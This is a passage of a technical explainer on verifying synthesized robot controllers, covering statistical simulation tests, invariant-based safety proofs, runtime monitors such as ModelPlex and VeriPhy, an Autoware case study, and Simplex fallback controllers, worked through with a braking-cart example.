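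The final regions were 6 times larger for the cart and 224 times larger for the drone than those from the linear model. Controllers from four standard reinforcement-learning methods failed the test even in the smaller regions. On the cart, they broke a safety limit in 2.6% to 13.7% of runs, although their average scores during training had levelled off at similar values.

The guarantee applies only to simulated scenarios, and some controllers that passed did not transfer. An early cart controller passed the test for its smaller region but failed to stabilise the machine when the team deployed it. Two early drone controllers also passed, but neither completed its course in Gazebo, a different simulator from the one used for development. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer. That may be right, but the later controllers also had more training,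 so the comparison does not separate the two effects.

The final controllers worked on the physical cart and drone, even with a powerful fan blowing at them. Without the fan, the cart controller trained with noise in its readings and commands settled in 58 to 85 control steps, compared with 699 to 941 for the version trained without noise. Both cart controllers had passed the same test, so a pass did not indicate how well a controller would perform on hardware.

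Most of this procedure would work for a program. The statistical test only needs to run the controller, so the commands can come from a neural network or from code. An engineer could define the region, return failed runs to the coding agent, restart the test after each edit and enlarge the region after a pass. Only the training step would have to change. The original method makes small random changes to the network's weights and keeps moving in the direction that improves results. It could tune a program's thresholds and gains in the same way, but an agent or a program search would have to add any condition missing from the code.

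### When conditions change

All the statistical guarantees assume that deployment resembles the conditions in the sample. If a fraction q of operation is under new conditions where errors could be any size, an upper limit of p on the failure rate rises to (1 − q)p + q. With p = 0.5% and q = 10%, the limit rises from 0.5% to 10.45%. Collecting more samples under the old conditions reduces p but doesn't change q.

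Wear can invalidate a bound even if the code doesn't change. The cart's worn brakes added 37 cm to its stopping distance. If an engineer had measured a gap of 5 cm with new pads and allowed for only that, the cart would no longer stop in time. A wet floor could have the same effect within minutes.

A new site may need its own measurements. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reports that the measured gap differed enough between environments to tell them apart. An engineer can measure each floor separately and use the largest bound, or sample all the expected floors, loads and battery levels from the start.

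Changing the program can also change the conditions. Akella and colleagues chose states and commands at random, but a program might spend most of its time at full speed near walls, where errors may be unusually large. A bound that holds for 99.5% of random steps could then fail on most of the steps the program takes, especially if the program came from a search that exploited the simulator's errors. Paired runs of the frozen program avoid this problem because they sample the states it visits, but they must be repeated for each new version. Any of these changes can also happen after deployment, so the robot needs a way to check the bound while it operates.

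## Proofs about a controller and a model of its physics

A program that has passed any number of test runs can still fail the next one. A closed-loop safety proof shows that if the system starts in an allowed state, no run of this program with this model of the plant reaches an unsafe state. If the model is right, the proof rules out even failures too rare for testing to find.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) found failures of this kind in decision trees, programs consisting entirely of nested conditions. The six trees it selected balance a pole on a simulated cart for an average of at least 490 steps out of 500, but its verifier could not prove any of them safe for even 200 steps. One tree failed within 200 steps from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so an engineer would need about 25 million test runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. A proof over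 too few steps would also miss this failure. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) verified a similar tree for ten steps, and all six *VESPA* trees pass that test.

### How an invariant covers every run

Many safety proofs rely on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. If no unsafe state satisfies the condition, the system can never reach one. For the braking cart, the invariant is that it always has room to stop:

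d ≥ v²/(2B),

where d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and B is the deceleration of the brakes. Suppose the cart starts with enough room. Braking reduces the remaining distance and the stopping distance by the same amount, so the cart still has enough room afterwards. The program accelerates only when its rule permits, and the rule ensures enough room at the end of the cycle. In the earlier example, the cart that starts to accelerate at 1.3075 m ends the cycle with exactly the 1.1025 m it needs to stop. A cart that hits the wall while moving has no distance left and a speed above zero, which the invariant excludes.

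This short argument covers every starting distance and speed that satisfies the invariant, and runs of any length. Most machines have no invariant that is so easy to write down. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used a constraint solver to search for one. Their first example is an inverted pendulum, which falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. It starts within 20 degrees of upright, turning at no more than 20 degrees per second, and is unsafe if either number reaches 90. The program is one line:

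```
return -12.05 * angle - 5.87 * angular_velocity
```

The solver looks for a polynomial E in the two variables that meets three requirements:

- E is positive in every unsafe state.
- E is zero or negative in every starting state.
- E never increases when the program and the model advance the pendulum by one step.

E then starts at or below zero and stays there, so the pendulum never reaches an unsafe state. The user chooses the polynomial's maximum degree. At degree four, the pendulum's polynomial has 15 coefficients for the solver to find. A platoon of eight cars has 16 variables, so its degree-four polynomial has 4,845 coefficients, and verification took nine minutes. At degree eight it has 735,471, and the solver found no invariant within two hours. A program may still be safe when the search fails, because a different kind of invariant might prove it.

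### From a neural network to a proved program

Zhu and colleagues obtained the pendulum's program by distilling a trained neural network, which served as an oracle, a black box that supplies a good action for any state. The user provides a sketch of the program, here a weighted sum of the angle and the angular velocity. The search starts with both weights at zero. It shifts them in a random direction and in the opposite direction, simulates both versions and moves towards the one whose actions are closer to the network's, with a large penalty for entering unsafe states.

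When the team limited the strength of the control action, they could not find a safe linear program by learning one directly, but they quickly found one when it had a network to imitate.

If verification fails, the system uses a counterexample to try again. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) describes the usual version of this loop. A synthesizer finds a program that works on a finite set of test inputs, and a verifier looks for another input on which the program fails. If the verifier finds one, it adds it to the set and the synthesizer tries again. Zhu and colleagues' verifier can't always supply a failing input, because it may fail to find an invariant even when the program is safe. Their system therefore treats any starting state not yet covered by a proof as a counterexample. It tries to synthesize a program and prove it safe for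 the whole starting region, and after each failure it halves the region around that state. Once a proof succeeds, the system saves the program with its invariant and moves on to a starting state that no invariant covers yet.

For one oscillating system with two variables, x and y, the first program's invariant did not cover the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2. A second program covered the rest of the starting region, and the system combined the two:

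```
if   E1(x, y) <= 0: return 0.39*x - 1.41*y
elif E2(x, y) <= 0: return 0.88*x - 2.34*y
else: abort
```

Neither program has a proof for the whole starting region, but the combination does, because each branch keeps the system inside its own invariant. The formulas for the action are easy to read, but the conditions are harder, because E1 is a polynomial with 12 terms and a person can't easily see which states it includes. In a stricter version of the pendulum task, the program has three such conditions, with coefficients as large as 115,496. A reviewer has to rely on the solver for these, even though the whole program would fit on one page.

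The loop might never finish, because the regions could keep shrinking indefinitely. In practice, it produced a proved program for each of the team's 15 benchmarks, taking between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes per benchmark.

### Using the program as a shield

The proof applies to the program, not to the network it imitates. Zhu and colleagues still let the network control the machine because it performs better, and they use the program as a shield. At each step, the shield uses the model to predict the state the network's action would produce. If that state satisfies the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the program's action.

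The team simulated each benchmark 1,000 times, for 5,000 steps per run. On seven benchmarks the network never failed and the shield never intervened. On the other eight, the shield prevented every failure. The table gives results for five of these.

| Task | Failures without shield | Interventions | Added computing time | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
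| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6% | 7 | 10 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 10% | 44 | 59 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6% | 39 | 55 |
| Filtered oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21% | 694 | 1,135 |

Across all 15 benchmarks, the shield added between 2% and 21% to the computing time, and the program alone always took longer to settle than the shielded network. Even the oscillator's 93,703 interventions were less than 2% of its five million decisions. About a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a search that weighed safety more heavily than closeness to the network. In the platoon, the network often chose another unsafe action right after a correction, so the shield intervened several times in a row.

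The simulations appear to use the same equations as the proofs. If so, a perfect safety record confirms that the software works as intended, but it is not evidence about a physical pendulum. The team also changed some of the machines, for example by making the cart's pole 15 cm longer, and synthesized a new shield for the longer pole in four minutes. But they gave the synthesizer the new length, and on a real machine someone would first have to notice the change.

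### Training on the verifier's worst case

*Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (Wang and Zhu, 2023) presents VEL, a system that uses the size of a proof's failure to improve the program. The loop of Zhu and colleagues instead reduces the starting region when a proof fails. VEL's verifier starts with the whole set of allowed starting states and calculates, one control step at a time, a set that contains every state the system could reach but is slightly larger than necessary. It then calculates a loss, which is how far the worst state in those sets violates the specification. For example, if x must end at or below 0.05 and the final set extends to 0.08, the loss is 0.03, whereas a loss of zero would prove that the program meets the specification.

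VEL changes the program's numbers slightly in opposite directions, runs the verifier on both versions and moves the numbers in the direction that reduces the loss. Unlike the loss in ordinary training, this loss covers states that no simulated run has visited. It also covers some that no run could visit, because the verifier's calculated sets of states are too large. The training therefore favours programs that are easy to prove safe, and may change one that was already safe.

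VEL produced verified programs for all 14 of its benchmarks. Seven needed no further training. The other seven had done well in simulation but failed verification at first, and VEL took between 2 seconds and just over 3 minutes to find versions that passed. Most of the final proofs took less than 10 seconds. Wang and Zhu also ran two existing verifiers on neural networks trained for the same tasks, and on four tasks neither could verify the network. These results support Verma's expectation that short programs would be easier for automated tools to check.

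VEL's safety proofs apply to a version of the program in which each `if` blends its two branches, which makes training smoother. For example, if the condition is that a quantity is at least zero and the quantity is 0.5, the first branch gets 62% of the weight and the second gets 38%, whereas an ordinary `if` would use only the first. An engineer who deploys the same program text with ordinary conditions is therefore running a program that VEL has not proved safe.

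König and colleagues also use a verifier's findings in training, but as new starting states. Their system traces each violation back several steps, to a state where the controller may still be able to avoid it, and starts half of the practice runs from such states. On a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, 53 of 60 attempts produced a proved tree, compared with 46 when practice began only from the usual states. On the cart-pole task, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 64 to at least 93, but no tree was proved safe for the required 200 steps because the verifier ran out of memory. The average score fell from 496 to 423, perhaps because practice runs ended at 200 steps while the score counts up to 500.

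### What happens between control steps

A program issues commands at separate instants, while the machine moves continuously. The proofs of Zhu and colleagues and of König and colleagues cover only the state at those instants. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, illustrate the danger with a sketch of a drone that is inside its safety corridor whenever the controller checks but briefly leaves it between checks.

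Suppose a drone must not touch a ceiling and its program runs every 0.2 seconds. The program cuts the thrust when the drone is 3 cm below the ceiling and rising at 0.98 m/s. In the model, gravity returns the drone to the same height exactly 0.2 seconds later, so a proof that checks the height only when the program runs would succeed. Between those two checks the drone would rise 4.9 cm, so the real drone hits the ceiling. Someone reading the code would see a sensible rule that cuts the thrust near the ceiling, and might not think about the time between commands.

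The unseen rise is at most aT²/8, where a is the greatest downward acceleration and T is the time between commands. When T is 0.02 seconds, the rise is at most half a millimetre. An engineer can therefore run the program more often, or require 5 cm of extra clearance at each instant. Neither change corrects a model that is inaccurate within the step. Zhu and colleagues assume that rates of change stay constant during each step, and acknowledge that this can be a poor approximation for some systems. For the accelerating cart, this assumption would give a distance of 0.200 m per cycle instead of 0.205 m.

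Schilling and colleagues avoid both problems by calculating a set that contains every state the machine could pass through during the step, as VEL also does. When the set at a control instant lies on both sides of a threshold in the tree, they split it and follow each part separately. With this method they proved that a drone controlled by a tree with 177 nodes stays in its corridor throughout a run. They also verified a much smaller tree for the cart and pole:

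```
if angle <= -0.014 or angular_velocity <= -0.201:
    push_left()
else:
    push_right()
```

From a small set of starting states, the pole stays within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of upright. The calculation eventually produced no new combinations of angle and angular velocity, so this bound holds forever. However, the program never reads the cart's position and the specification covers only the pole, so the proof doesn't rule out the cart rolling off the end of a real track while the pole stays upright.

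Schilling and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide, for every decision tree, whether a system with no time limit will reach its goal safely. This holds even for very simple plants, because a tree and a plant together can simulate any computer program. Practical verifiers therefore sometimes stop without an answer.

### What the proofs take for granted

Every proof of this kind depends on premises about the machine, the computer and the specification.

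| Premise | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The equations of motion and the limits on disturbances are right | Worn brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 |
| The program receives the true state | A distance sensor reads 10 cm too long |
| The computer's arithmetic matches the proof's | Rounding moves a reading across a threshold |
| Every control cycle finishes on time | A cycle takes 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1 |
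| The compiler preserves the program's meaning | The machine code behaves differently from the source code |
| The specification includes everything that matters | The cart rolls off the track with its pole upright |

A measurement error has much the same effect as weak brakes. If the distance sensor reads 10 cm too long, the cart can accelerate when it has only 1.2075 m left, and then hits the wall at 0.63 m/s. Subtracting the largest possible sensor error from each reading restores the proof, but only if that error is known.

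Limits on disturbances such as wind are also hard to establish. Zhu and colleagues allow for disturbances within fixed limits and suggest estimating the limits by fitting a normal distribution to data. But a normal distribution is unbounded, so some disturbances will exceed any fixed limits. With limits at three standard deviations, this will happen in about one step in 370, or 13 or 14 steps in a run of 5,000. One such step may do no harm, but the proof no longer guarantees safety after it.

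Mathematicians can remove some of the other premises by modelling the computer in more detail. *Using Ellipsoidal Domains to Analyze Control Systems Software* (2009) describes its own verification as "not strictly correct" because it ignores floating-point rounding. König and colleagues round the edges of every calculated set outwards, so the error can make a set too large but never too small. For the compiler, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points to CompCert, a realistic C compiler that researchers proved correct in 2005.

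### Cheaper proofs about code

Until recently, proofs of this kind were too expensive for most software projects. In May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) still described verified code as so expensive that companies rarely used it in production. That October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how the AI company and its partner Theorem had used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work had previously taken experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

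EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that the programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, for inputs under 64 MB. The proofs are about compiled code, so they do not rely on the compiler being correct. They assume a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

An engineer could probably obtain a similar proof for a synthesized controller. The proof would remove the premise about the compiler and, with a suitable model of the processor's number format, the premise about arithmetic. But with such a proof for its program, the braking cart would still hit the wall when its brakes are weak.

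The library proofs also depend on a model, but it is a model of a computer, and manufacturers design processors to follow a published instruction set. No comparable specification determines how the cart's brakes behave. As proofs about code become easier to produce, the weaker part of the argument is increasingly its physical premises, such as the value of B and the accuracy of the distance sensor. An engineer can support these premises only by measuring the machine.

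## Runtime monitors that check whether the proof still applies

An engineer can measure the cart's brakes in the workshop, but the pads keep wearing after that. A runtime monitor is code that checks measurements or commands against a stated condition while the machine operates. If that condition were the safety requirement itself, the alarm would sound too late, when the cart touched the wall. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead derives the condition from the safety proof. Its monitors check whether the machine still behaves like the model in the proof, and the proof applies to the real run as long as it does.

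### Control and physics in one program

The proof is about a hybrid program, which describes the control code and the physics together. It combines sudden changes, such as a new command, with continuous ones, such as motion. Written informally, the braking cart's hybrid program is:

```
repeat any number of times:
    choose one:
        a := -B
        a := A    (only if d >= v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv))
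    t := 0
    follow d' = -v, v' = a, t' = 1 while v >= 0 and t <= T
```

Here d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed, a is the acceleration and t is a timer. A prime (') denotes a rate of change, so d' = −v means the distance shrinks at the cart's speed. The last line lets the cart move for at most T seconds before the code must choose again.

The program allows the cart to brake at any time and to accelerate whenever the rule permits. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives two reasons for leaving these choices open: nobody can know exactly what the surroundings will do, and a model without every detail of the controller is easier to work with. Leaving out those details is especially useful for synthesized controllers, because the proof covers any controller that keeps to the permitted choices. An engineer can replace a ten-line program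 with a 1,000-line one from a coding agent without repeating the proof, as long as the new program also keeps to those choices.

Proofs about hybrid programs use a language called differential dynamic logic. If α is a hybrid program, [α]P means that P is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P is true after at least one run. The safety claim is that if the cart starts with enough room to stop, then [cart] d ≥ 0.

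KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, accepts such a claim only if the stated assumptions are sufficient. This can expose assumptions that people overlook. Platzer's example is the claim that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height, which is false if someone throws the ball upwards at the start.

### From a proof to a check on two measurements

After each control cycle, the monitor has the old distance and speed, d and v, the new values, d⁺ and v⁺, and the elapsed time, t⁺. It checks whether the model could have produced the new values from the old ones in that time. The logic expresses this condition as ⟨cart⟩(d = d⁺ and v = v⁺ and t = t⁺). Only one run of the program has to match the measurements, whereas the safety proof covers all runs.

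A robot can't easily evaluate this formula while it moves, because the formula contains a loop, open choices and differential equations. ModelPlex therefore uses the theorem prover to simplify it in advance. For the cart, the steps are as follows:

- Checking one cycle at a time removes the loop.
- The choice between braking and accelerating becomes an "or", with the acceleration rule attached to its second half.
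- Solving the equations of motion gives the speed and distance after t seconds.
- Substituting the measured time and the measured values leaves only arithmetic.

For a cycle in which the cart brakes, the result is

v⁺ = v − Bt⁺ and d⁺ = d − vt⁺ + B(t⁺)²/2, with v⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T.

The prover justifies every step, so any pair of measurements that passes this check corresponds to a run of the model. Mitsch and Platzer show that the condition is easy to get wrong by hand. In their main example, a program controls the flow into a water tank and resets a timer in each cycle. A careless reader might conclude that the measured time must be zero.

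A monitor that required exact equality would raise an alarm at the slightest deviation, so a practical model allows a range of behaviour. If the brakes provide a deceleration of at least B, the condition on speed becomes v⁺ ≤ v − Bt⁺.

ModelPlex proves that if the machine starts in an allowed state and every pair of consecutive measurements passes the check, then every measured state is safe. This is because each cycle that passes is a run of the model, so the whole sequence of cycles is also a run, and the safety proof covers every run. To guarantee safety between measurements as well, Mitsch and Platzer have to assume a limit on how far the physics departs from the model.

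The finished checks are small. The conditions on the controller's decisions contain 78 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators for a cruise control, 108 for a ground robot and 163 for a system that enforces speed limits. ModelPlex derived the conditions for each system in less than 25 seconds.

### Checking the decision, the response and the next cycle

ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor, which run at different points in the control cycle.

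| Monitor | When it runs | What it can catch on the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before a command reaches the motors | The program accelerates with too little room |
| Model monitor | After the cart has moved | The brakes are weak or the cycle took too long |
| Prediction monitor | Before a command reaches the motors | A small disturbance could make the command unsafe |

If the cart is moving at 2 m/s with 1.25 m left and its program chooses to accelerate, the controller monitor rejects the command because the rule requires 1.3075 m, and the cart brakes instead. Like the shield of Zhu and colleagues, the monitor works without any proof about the program that chose the command.

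Mitsch and Platzer tested the controller and model monitors on a simulated water tank whose controller ran every two seconds. After four seconds, the controller chose an unsafe inflow, and the controller monitor replaced the command before it took effect. Later, some extra water flowed in for two seconds. The controller monitor couldn't detect this because there was nothing wrong with the command. The model monitor detected it at the next check, early enough to keep the tank from overflowing.

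A prediction monitor allows for such disturbances in advance. Suppose bumps and slopes can change the cart's acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s² for one cycle. Before letting the cart accelerate from 2 m/s, the monitor calculates the worst case, in which the cart covers 0.2075 m and reaches 2.15 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 1.156 m, so the monitor requires about 1.36 m of room instead of 1.31 m.

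This is enough if the disturbance passes and the brakes then work as the model assumes. But if the pads are worn and the brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s², the cart needs 1.675 m to stop and still hits the wall. The model has to include a lasting weakness like this.

### An alarm that comes too late

After one cycle of acceleration, the cart in the earlier example starts to brake at 2.1 m/s with 1.1025 m left. The model predicts a speed of at most 1.9 m/s after 0.1 seconds of braking, but the worn brakes have slowed the cart only to 1.95 m/s, so the model monitor raises an alarm.

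The alarm is correct but comes too late, because the cart needs 1.27 m to stop and only about 0.90 m remains. The cart is already braking as hard as it can, so it hits the wall at 1.05 m/s, as it would have without a monitor. The monitor could not have raised the alarm a cycle earlier, because the cart was accelerating then and its speed could not be used to check the brakes.

The cart could test its brakes while it has plenty of room. If it brakes for 0.1 seconds at 2 m/s, 5 m from the wall, good brakes slow it to 1.8 m/s or less, while the worn ones leave it at 1.85 m/s. The alarm comes with 4.8 m left, and the cart needs only 1.14 m to stop. However, a test on dry floor does not show how the brakes will perform on a wet patch closer to the wall.

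Another solution is to use different values of B in the control rule and the monitor. Suppose the rule uses a weaker braking value of 1.5 m/s², while the monitor still checks for 2 m/s². The cart now starts braking with 1.47 m left. After 0.1 seconds, the monitor raises the same alarm, but the cart has 1.27 m left and can just stop in time. The engineer learns about the worn pads without a collision, but the cart has to leave a larger stopping margin on every approach.

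### From a proved model to machine code

A monitor is also a program, so an error in its code could stop the proof's guarantee from holding on the robot. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with a chain of proofs from the hybrid program to the machine code that runs on the robot.

KeYmaera X first proves that the model is safe. ModelPlex then derives the monitors, and VeriPhy builds them into a wrapper around the controller, which can be any program and needs no proof. In each cycle, the wrapper gets a command from the controller, checks it and substitutes a safe one if the check fails. After sending the command to the motors, it reads the sensors again and checks the machine's response. A compiler that has itself been proved correct translates the wrapper into machine code.

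The safety proof uses exact numbers, but the processor rounds them. VeriPhy therefore represents each number by two 32-bit integers, a lower bound that it rounds down and an upper bound that it rounds up, so the true value always lies between them. A comparison can come out as true, false or unknown. For example, if the cart's distance lies between 1.307 and 1.308 m and the rule requires 1.3075 m, the result is unknown. VeriPhy treats an unknown result like a failed check, so the cart brakes. If a bound becomes too large for 32 bits, VeriPhy replaces it with infinity, which is also safe.

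The engineer still has to trust the core code of the theorem provers, an arithmetic solver and the drivers that connect the wrapper to the sensors and motors. The controller must be unable to overwrite the wrapper's memory, which matters if a coding agent wrote the controller and it runs on the same computer as the wrapper. The proof also assumes that the sensor readings are correct.

Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on a GoPiGo3, a small wheeled Raspberry Pi robot. The model of the robot assumes that it can change speed instantly. The robot may drive only if the obstacle is farther away than it could travel in one control cycle. That distance is at most 5.5 cm, given a top speed of 25 cm/s and a cycle of up to 0.22 seconds. The real robot needs another 2.5 cm to stop, and the team allowed for this in the distance readings.

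The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it. A correct controller stopped the robot without intervention. A deliberately faulty one jumped to full speed near the obstacle, and the controller monitor rejected its command. The safe command replaced it about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. The robot also stopped in time when an obstacle moved towards it. Bohrer and colleagues do not say how many trials they ran, so the tests show that the method can work on hardware but give no failure rate.

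The simulations included large disturbances and an obstacle that moved towards the robot. The monitor of the plant's response detected both. According to the paper's text, the fallback then kept the robot safe, but a figure caption reports collisions.

VeriPhy checks only that the robot has enough distance left for the rest of the cycle, not that its motion matches an exact prediction. This prevents false alarms from small sensor errors. But a similar check on the cart might require only that it still has room to stop. The cart would then pass 5 m from the wall despite its worn brakes, and the engineer would lose the early warning.

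### When the sensors are inexact

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to sensors with a known maximum error. The controller must choose commands that are safe for every true value consistent with the reading. The monitor raises an alarm only if no pair of possible true values, one from before the cycle and one from after, fits the model.

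Suppose the cart's speed sensor can be wrong by 0.05 m/s in either direction. A reading of 2.1 m/s means the true speed is at most 2.15 m/s. After 0.1 seconds, good brakes would reduce the speed to at most 1.95 m/s, which the sensor could report as 2.00 m/s. The worn brakes produce a reading of 1.95 m/s, so the monitor raises no alarm.

Comparing only consecutive readings may never reveal the fault. In each cycle, the worn brakes slow the cart by 0.05 m/s less than they should, but the monitor has to tolerate discrepancies of up to 0.10 m/s. If the sensor's error stays constant, the cart can reach the wall while braking without triggering an alarm.

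Mitsch and Platzer solve this by carrying the range of possible true values forward from cycle to cycle. With good brakes, a cart that starts at 2.15 m/s or less is moving at 1.55 m/s or less after three cycles. The sensor on the cart with worn brakes reads 1.65 m/s, so the cart's true speed is at least 1.60 m/s. No speed fits both conditions, so the monitor raises an alarm. Detection takes 0.3 seconds instead of 0.1, so a brake test with this sensor has to last longer and start farther from the wall.

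In simulations of the water tank with an inexact level sensor, 94% of the steps that the monitor passed did comply with the model, and it passed 93% of all compliant steps. With perfect sensors, it classified every step correctly.

Allowing for sensor errors can also make the conditions much longer. The condition for a train controller has 206 operators, but the one for a ground robot has 10,980 because the tool's attempt to simplify it timed out after two minutes. A computer can still evaluate a formula that long, but a person could not realistically check it by reading.

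### A driving controller in two simulators

In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) writes that earlier tests of ModelPlex on autonomous vehicles used only simple simulators, without a practical driving system. Ishii applied the same approach to Autoware, an open-source driving system also used on real vehicles.

The study covers the code that makes the car follow a planned path. One routine steers towards a point on the path ahead, and a PID controller sets the acceleration. Ishii's detailed model of this code contains trigonometric functions, which make proofs difficult. A simpler model describes how the target point moves relative to the car. It also replaces both routines with a free choice of steering and acceleration, subject to three main conditions:

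- The arc along which the car is steering passes close enough to the target.
- The acceleration stays between −1.5 and 1.5 m/s² and does not make the car roll backwards.
- The car's speed is close enough to the target speed, or the car has enough distance left to correct it.

Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove that a car that always meets these conditions stays within a narrow strip around its arc and, if it reaches the target, arrives at an acceptable speed. Ishii also proved that as long as the car is moving and the target is still ahead, some sequence of commands will get it there.

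The monitor checks whether Autoware meets the conditions. Ishii wrote it by hand and ran it on recorded data after each drive had ended. The drives were simulated on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. Ishii attempted 163 drives in a simple simulator that comes with Autoware and the same 163 in AWSIM, which has a more detailed physics engine. A script split the recordings into segments, each following the car towards one target point. The table shows the results with tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s.

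| Result | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions held and the car reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions held but the car missed the target | 0% | 0% |
| A condition failed but the car reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A condition failed and the car missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| The segment did not meet the starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |

In simulation, the car reached the target whenever all the conditions held, for all 42 combinations of tolerances that Ishii tried. The proof shows only that the car can reach the target, so the evidence that Autoware will choose the right commands comes from these simulations.

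Ishii concludes that Autoware follows its path to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m and 0.8 m/s. These are the tolerances at which the conditions best matched whether the car reached its target. They are not guaranteed limits, because at 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s the car missed the target in at least 5.7% of segments in one simulator and 10.3% in the other. With a position tolerance of 0.05 m, all the conditions held in only 63.9% and 43.7% of segments.

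These percentages also leave out the worst drives. Seven drives in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM produced no recordings because planning or control failed. Other AWSIM drives ended before the car reached its destination, and Ishii could not determine why.

The same controller code ran in both simulators, but it met the conditions less often in the more detailed one. An engineer could run the same script on recordings from a real car to find out how often the proof applies on the road, and whether that is even less often than in the detailed simulator. The failed conditions would indicate where the model is wrong.

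### Faults that pass every check

A monitor compares the machine with a model, so it cannot detect violations of a requirement that the model leaves out. For example, a monitor based on the earlier pole-balancing proof would report no fault if the cart rolled off the end of its track. Ishii's conditions likewise cover only how well the car follows its path, not other vehicles or pedestrians.

A monitor can also miss a constant sensor error. If the braking cart's distance sensor always reads 10 cm too long, the changes between readings are still correct, so the cart appears to follow the model. When the cart hits the wall, the sensor still reads 10 cm, the distance the cart would need to stop from its remaining speed, so even the last check passes. The method for inexact sensors helps only if the engineer has allowed for an error of at least 10 cm. Otherwise, someone has to compare the sensor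 with an independent measurement.

Finally, a passed check covers only the cycle that has just ended. A prediction monitor looks one cycle ahead, but only within the limits that its designer assumed. Brakes that have just passed a test may barely slow the cart on a patch of oil. If a person steps out 50 cm in front of a cart moving at 2 m/s, the distance reading drops suddenly and the model monitor raises an alarm at its next check, but the cart needs a metre to stop even with good brakes.

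## Fallback controllers and rule checks during operation

A runtime monitor only detects a problem. The response usually comes from a fallback controller, which is simpler and trusted, and takes over from the main one. The braking cart's fallback is a single command to brake, which works only if it comes while the cart still has room to stop.

### Switching to a trusted controller

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. An untrusted controller does the job well, a trusted fallback does little except keep the machine safe, and a decision module selects one of them in every control cycle. *S3A* (2012) lists early uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. The Simplex architecture requires no proof about the untrusted controller, and neither do the monitors derived from proofs or the shield of Zhu and colleagues.

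*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy every safety limit at that moment, from recoverable ones. A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the system within the limits from then on. The cart's state is admissible as long as the cart isn't touching the wall, but it is recoverable only if d ≥ v²/(2B), the invariant from the earlier proof. At 2 m/s with 0.5 m left, the state is admissible but not recoverable, because no command can prevent the collision.

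A decision module that waits until the cart leaves the recoverable set therefore acts too late. One that checks only whether the current state is recoverable can also act too late, because the cart may leave the set before the next check. At 2 m/s with 1.05 m left, the cart can still stop, because it needs 1 m. If the module lets the program accelerate for one more cycle of 0.1 seconds, the cart reaches 2.1 m/s with 0.845 m left and hits the wall at about 1 m/s. Designers usually shrink the recoverable set by a margin that covers one cycle of movement and switch at the edge of the smaller set. The cart's rule for accelerating, which requires 1.3075 m at this speed, already includes such a margin.

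The recoverable set depends on the fallback. If the cart carried glassware and its fallback braked at only 1 m/s², it would need 2 m to stop from the same speed. Worn brakes also shrink the set. For a machine with many joints, the set is hard to calculate, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that this difficulty limits how good a switching rule can be.

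Checking the fallback's plan during operation is one way to avoid the calculation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the fallback with such checks. Methods of this kind test a whole sequence of commands before the machine relies on it, and return to a stored safe sequence if the test runs out of time. The fallback could then be a synthesized program too, although the test still needs an accurate model of the machine.

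### When stopping is unsafe

Unlike the cart, an aircraft in flight cannot brake to a stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a fallback saved an F-16 student pilot in May 2016. The pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

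In this case the untrusted controller was a person. The rescue shows that switching to a fallback can work on a real aircraft under extreme conditions, but a single event doesn't give a success rate. It also shows that a fallback sometimes has to do more than shut the system down, since a command to cut the engine would have been easy to write and verify but would have let the aircraft crash.

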